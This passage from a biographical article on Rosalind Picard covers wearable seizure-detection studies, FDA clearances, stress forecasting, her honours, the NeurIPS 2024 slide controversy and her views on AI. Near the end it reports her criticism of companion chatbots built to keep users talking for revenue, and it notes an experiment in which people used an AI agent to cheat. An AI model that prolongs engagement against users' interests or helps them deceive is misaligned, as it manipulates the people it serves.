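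Onorati, Picard and colleagues improved the method in a 2017 study at six clinical sites, and in 2021 they published a prospective hospital study of the detector. The results of all three were:

| Study | Patients | Convulsive seizures | Share detected | False alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 80 | 16 | 94% | 0.74 |
| 2017 | 69 | 55 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 2021, ages 6 to 20 | 85 | 35 | 92% | 1.26 |
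| 2021, ages 21 to 63 | 67 | 31 | 94% | 0.57 |

In 2012 and 2017, the researchers built and tested their detectors on stored recordings. For the 2021 study, they fixed the algorithm beforehand, and three neurologists independently identified the seizures from video and brain recordings. The detector caught nearly the same share of seizures as in 2017 but gave many more false alarms. The 2021 figures are the better guide to what a buyer could expect, though hospital patients spend more time in bed than people at home. Empatica employees co-wrote both later papers, so independent replication would be valuable.

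At the 2021 rates, an adult with one convulsive seizure a month would get about 17 false alarms for every seizure, and a child about 38. Families may well accept this if they fear a death at night, but some will probably start to ignore the alerts.

### Could an alert prevent a death?

In 2017 Picard and colleagues published *Wrist sensor reveals sympathetic hyperactivity and hypoventilation before probable SUDEP*, a report on a single patient who died while wearing a sensor. The recording showed signs of intense sympathetic activity and weakened breathing before death. The death was called "probable" SUDEP because it fitted the definition but there was no autopsy. The report gives a rare view of what may happen in the last minutes, and it supports the idea that someone who arrived quickly might be able to help.

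It can't show that an alert would have saved the patient. The three detection studies can't either, because they compared alarms with seizures, and nobody compared deaths among people with and without alerts. A trial that did so would have to be huge, because SUDEP kills only about one adult with epilepsy in 1,000 each year. If 10,000 people wore the device for a year, 10,000 others didn't, and the device halved the risk, there would be about five deaths among the wearers and ten among the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An alert also helps only if a caregiver is close enough to respond.

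### FDA clearances and products up to 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Embrace for adults in January 2018, and Empatica promoted it as the first smartwatch with FDA clearance for use in neurology. It was the first seizure-monitoring watch the FDA cleared, but not the first wearable seizure monitor. In February 2017 the FDA had authorized one from Brain Sentinel, a Texas company, that straps to the upper arm and measures the muscle's electrical activity. That decision created a regulatory category for seizure monitors that don't rely on brain recordings, and the FDA later cleared Embrace in that category.

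To get FDA clearance, a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it doesn't have to show that the device reduces deaths. The FDA cleared Embrace only for use during periods of rest, in addition to other seizure monitoring. In January 2019 it extended the clearance to children aged six and over.

In February 2024 Empatica replaced the Embrace line with EpiMonitor, which detects the same kind of seizure using a newer watch, EmbracePlus, and a phone app. By then the company had expanded beyond epilepsy. The FDA had cleared its health-monitoring platform in November 2022 for measurements including blood oxygen, skin temperature and electrodermal activity, and added pulse and breathing rate a year later. In October 2025 Empatica bought PKG Health, which makes software for tracking Parkinson's disease, and in January 2026 the FDA cleared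 EmbraceMini, a smaller device for monitoring sleep and activity. Autistic teenagers tried the first prototypes, but much of the current range is for drug companies running clinical trials.

### Forecasting stress

At MIT, Picard's group worked with the Japanese electronics company NEC to study stress using wearable sensors. In *Daytime Data and LSTM can Forecast Tomorrow's Stress, Health, and Happiness* (2019), Umematsu, Sano and Picard trained a neural network to forecast students' stress the next day from seven days of data. Using only daytime readings from wearable sensors, the network was right 80.4% of the time, as accurate as when it also had phone data, surveys and night-time readings.

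NEC and the Media Lab went further in studying chronic stress, collecting more than 250,000 hours of data. Chronic stress is harder to study than short-term stress because it builds up over weeks or months. Skin conductance can also rise for reasons other than stress, as it did in the sleeping volunteer of 2010. A working system would appeal to employers, but they would have trouble using it in the EU. In its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission said that the exception for medical and safety uses doesn't extend to general monitoring of stress at work.

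## Honours, professional service and public role

Picard's first major honour as a researcher came in 2005, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional society, made her a Fellow. The citation listed image and video analysis before affective computing. Later citations did not mention images and focused increasingly on sensors and health. The MIT Media Lab's biography of Picard quotes the citations for her IEEE and ACM fellowships, MIT News printed the one from the National Academy of Engineering, and the IEEE Boston Section lists the one for her 2026 medal.

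| Year | Honour | What it rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | IEEE Fellow | "contributions to image and video analysis and affective computing" |
| 2019 | Member of the National Academy of Engineering | "contributions to affective and wearable computing" |
| 2021 | Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | "contributions to physiological signal sensing for individual health and wellbeing" |
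| 2021 | Fellow of the National Academy of Inventors | Academic inventions that benefit society |
| 2022 | Lombardia è Ricerca prize | Computer science for safety, wellness and sustainable growth |
| 2026 | IEEE Medal for Innovations in Healthcare Technology | "pioneering contributions to wearable affective computing for health and wellbeing" |

The better date for Picard's IEEE Fellowship is 2005, though her MIT record gives 2004. IEEE announces its new Fellows shortly after its board meets in November, and they take the rank in the new year. The IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 2005* shows this in its title for that class. Picard probably heard the news in late 2004.

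The Italian region of Lombardy awarded Picard a prize of one million euros. She accepted it at La Scala, the Milan opera house, and gave the money to non-profit organizations for research in digital health and neurology that aims to save people with epilepsy and children at risk of sudden infant death.

Picard is named on over 100 patents. According to the MIT Media Lab, the National Academy of Inventors' 2021 class together held more than 4,800 US patents.

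Picard received the Trotter Prize from Texas A&M University in 2025. The prize is part of a lecture series, and she spoke there about the relationship between science and religion, which makes it an exception to the general move toward health.

### How the judges choose, and what that shows

Candidates for IEEE Fellow need someone else to nominate them, according to IEEE GRSS's *Fellow Information*. One of IEEE's technical societies first has people who know the candidate's work evaluate the nomination. A committee of 51 Fellows and a chair then scores it again, though its members may never have worked in the candidate's field. The board of directors makes the final decision. According to IEEE's *Fellow Committee*, new Fellows in any year can't exceed 0.1% of voting members.

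The National Academy of Engineering has a more closed election process. Under its bylaws, only active members can nominate a new active member. Committees of peers review the nominations, a membership committee draws up the ballot, and the active members vote. According to the University of Maryland, which advises its staff on such honours, the call for nominations comes between February and May, the vote the following January and the announcement in February. On that timetable, a member would have nominated Picard in the first half of 2018. She formally joined at a ceremony in Washington on 6 October 2019, according to the MIT Media Lab.

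IEEE's Awards Board recommends a recipient for the medal, and the board of directors approves the choice, as described in MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind W. Picard receives 2026 IEEE Medal for Innovations in Healthcare Technology*. IEEE scheduled the presentation for 24 April 2026 in New York. Picard was one of 24 people in that year's awards, according to the MIT Jameel Clinic, a research centre for AI in health where she is a principal investigator.

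These procedures are good evidence of her standing among engineers, because both specialists and people with no particular attachment to affective computing had to rate her work highly. But the deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't see which results persuaded the judges or what weaknesses they discussed. IEEE's criteria for Fellows also include service to professional societies and years in the profession. Such an honour is a judgement on a career and doesn't establish whether a face shows what a person feels or whether a seizure alert prevents deaths.

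The shift in the citations partly reflects who gave the awards. IEEE's society for engineering in medicine and biology sponsors the healthcare medal, so Picard could hardly have won it for image retrieval. The ACM citation is more informative because the ACM covers all of computing. It could have honoured Photobook or the 1997 book, but it chose her work on signals from the body.

Prizes for single papers are narrower and easier to interpret. Picard and her former student Jennifer Healey measured stress in Boston drivers with body sensors, and the journal that published their 2005 paper later honoured it as one of the best of its decade. In 2013 Ehsan Hoque, Picard and colleagues presented a paper on an automated coach for practising conversation at UbiComp, a conference on computing in everyday settings. The paper won a best-paper prize that year and the conference's 10-Year Impact Award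 in 2023. The 2023 award is stronger evidence of influence because the judges could see how other researchers had used the work.

### MIT posts and building a field

MIT promoted Picard to full professor in 2005. From 2015 to 2021 she was the founding faculty chair of MindHandHeart, a coalition of students, faculty and staff working to strengthen the MIT community. In July 2024 she became the Grover M. Hermann Professor in Health Sciences and Technology.

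She also did committee and editorial work in new fields. In 1998 she was a founding member of IEEE's technical committee on wearable information systems, when researchers still mostly built wearable computers for themselves. Affective computing later got its own conference, ACII, and Picard co-edited the proceedings of its first two meetings, in 2005 and 2007. The field also has an IEEE journal and a professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing, which made her a Fellow in 2019. That fellowship is weaker evidence of her wider reputation than her other honours, because it came from people working in the field she had named.

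Picard was a guest editor of the journal's special issue on ethics, a subject she had raised in her 1997 book. More recently, the *New England Journal of Medicine* invited her and other researchers in her group to edit a series on wearable health technology. Doctors read that journal far more than they read engineering journals, so the series probably made more of them aware of wearables than another technical paper would have. Picard has a commercial interest in the subject through Empatica, which is relevant to readers of the series.

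Picard also advised the computing division of the US National Science Foundation and the College of Computing at Georgia Tech, and sat on the editorial board of IEEE's main journal on pattern analysis. She has consulted for companies including Apple, Samsung, Motorola and the drug maker Merck.

### The NeurIPS keynote

On 13 December 2024 Picard gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Her abstract, *How to optimize what matters most?* (2024), was about the goals AI developers should pursue. One slide quoted a Chinese student, allegedly expelled from a top university for using AI, as saying that nobody at the student's school had taught morals or values. A note at the bottom added that most Chinese people Picard knew were "honest and morally upright". According to The Tech's *Prof. Rosalind Picard apologizes for comments at the 2024 NeurIPS conference* (2025), an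 audience member pointed out that she had given no nationality in her other examples, and asked her to remove this one. Researchers then criticized the slide on social media as stereotyping. In NeurIPS's *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), the board and organizers wrote that she had "needlessly singled out Chinese scholars" and violated the conference's code of conduct. Picard apologized on 14 December. In *Dr. Rosalind Picard’s Apology to the NeurIPS Community* she called the student's nationality irrelevant to her point and wrote that she had taken it off the slide. MIT's graduate student union and its Chinese students' association found her first response inadequate, and their open letter gathered 1,166 signatures. On 18 December Picard published a fuller statement, *NeurIPS* (2024), on the Media Lab's website. In it she acknowledged that Chinese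 students and colleagues often face deliberate stereotyping, and apologized for causing them additional pain.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Since then, Picard's most prominent public statements have been about chatbots that offer emotional support. "I think we may have a crisis on our hands," she told Pillay (2026) for an article in TIME. Two thirds of regular AI users ask chatbots for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters at least once a month, according to data from 70 countries that Pillay cited. AI companies are making their models better at detecting emotion in a voice and responding to it. Picard said she was "really troubled" because the companies were not using the technology "to help people flourish", as her field had intended. She was right to say "may", because Pillay wrote that nobody yet knows whether chatbots harm more people than they help.

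She explained her worry more fully to Christopher Watkin, who hosts a podcast for the Gospel Coalition, a Christian organization. Companion chatbots may begin with helpful suggestions, she said, but most come from companies that have to repay investors and earn more the longer people keep talking. She had noticed that chatbots now tend to end an answer by offering to do something else, and admitted that her own curiosity could keep her going too long. She said some people inside the companies are told to increase engagement but would rather improve their users' lives.

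Picard's group had built early versions of this technology. One program encouraged people to exercise by chatting with them for about five minutes a day, and the group consulted a therapist on how it should express empathy. The therapist's method was to rephrase what the person had said and add a word for the emotion. Picard asked whether this formula still worked on therapists who were seeing therapists themselves, and was told that it did. Using it in a machine felt disingenuous to her, and she wasn't sure it would work. But one man told the group that he had learned kinder ways to handle disagreements from the program, stopped using it, and practised them on his wife.

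Picard distinguishes software that helps people with their other relationships from software that replaces those relationships. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since both kinds of program might use the same sympathetic sentences. Length of use doesn't show which kind a program is, which was also the problem with her group's experiment on frustrated game players. Her objection would be stronger with a measure that does, such as whether users spend more or less time with friends after six months.

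She was most worried about children. She argued that they learn to give and take from people who expect something in return, and that a bot that supplies whatever a child wants can't teach that. She cited California's new law on companion chatbots, which requires an alert to young users after three hours, as a sign of how long the products can hold their attention. Some of her reasons were religious, though the argument about revenue doesn't depend on them. She told Watkin's audience that being loved by God and by other people is much greater than what a chatbot offers.

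### What she thinks machines lack

Picard told Watkin that AI systems do not think, feel or experience anything. Watkin raised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might become conscious if it simulated behaviour well enough for long enough. Picard answered that she knew how engineers design the chips and software, and that there was no consciousness in them. She allowed that other materials might make machine consciousness possible one day. Her reply doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because knowing how a machine works is not enough to determine which physical systems are conscious. She agreed that nobody is close to understanding consciousness.

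Picard said researchers chose the term "emotion recognition" in the same way as "dog recognition", to describe a program that applies the label a person would apply. Such a program might report interest when a listener nods and raises their eyebrows, though the listener may be bored and hoping to get through the conversation. She said experts understand the shorthand, but researchers have to be careful when they use it with the public.

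Picard was also sceptical about stress scores from consumer wearables, which she said are usually inaccurate because stress is much more complicated than what the devices compute. She trusted their sleep measurements more. The devices can show people who believe they lay awake all night that they did sleep. She said she had seen many young people's anxiety and depression ease once they slept better.

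Picard prefers AI that does one job and has been carefully tested. She cited the seizure watch as an agent to which people knowingly delegate a task. She added that someone who has a life-threatening seizure is about six times more likely to survive if another person is there, though that figure doesn't measure the watch's effect. General agents built on language models worried her because their developers trained them on the whole internet, including the parts nobody would want repeated. She also cited an experiment in which people reported dice rolls for small payments and cheated by leaving the reporting to an AI agent. She wanted guardrails on such systems and insisted that an agent's makers remain responsible for what it does.

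She described these agents as very bad at mathematics, which was out of date for the leading models. She also dismissed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as a silly thing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on when the world has more urgent needs. That view of priorities is defensible, but it doesn't show that the goal is out of reach.

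When Watkin asked her to describe a hopeful future, Picard suggested robots that clear minefields and robots like those in *Star Wars*, which help people without pretending to be human. She would like machines to remain recognizable as machines, perhaps by law, but said she didn't know the right way to achieve this.
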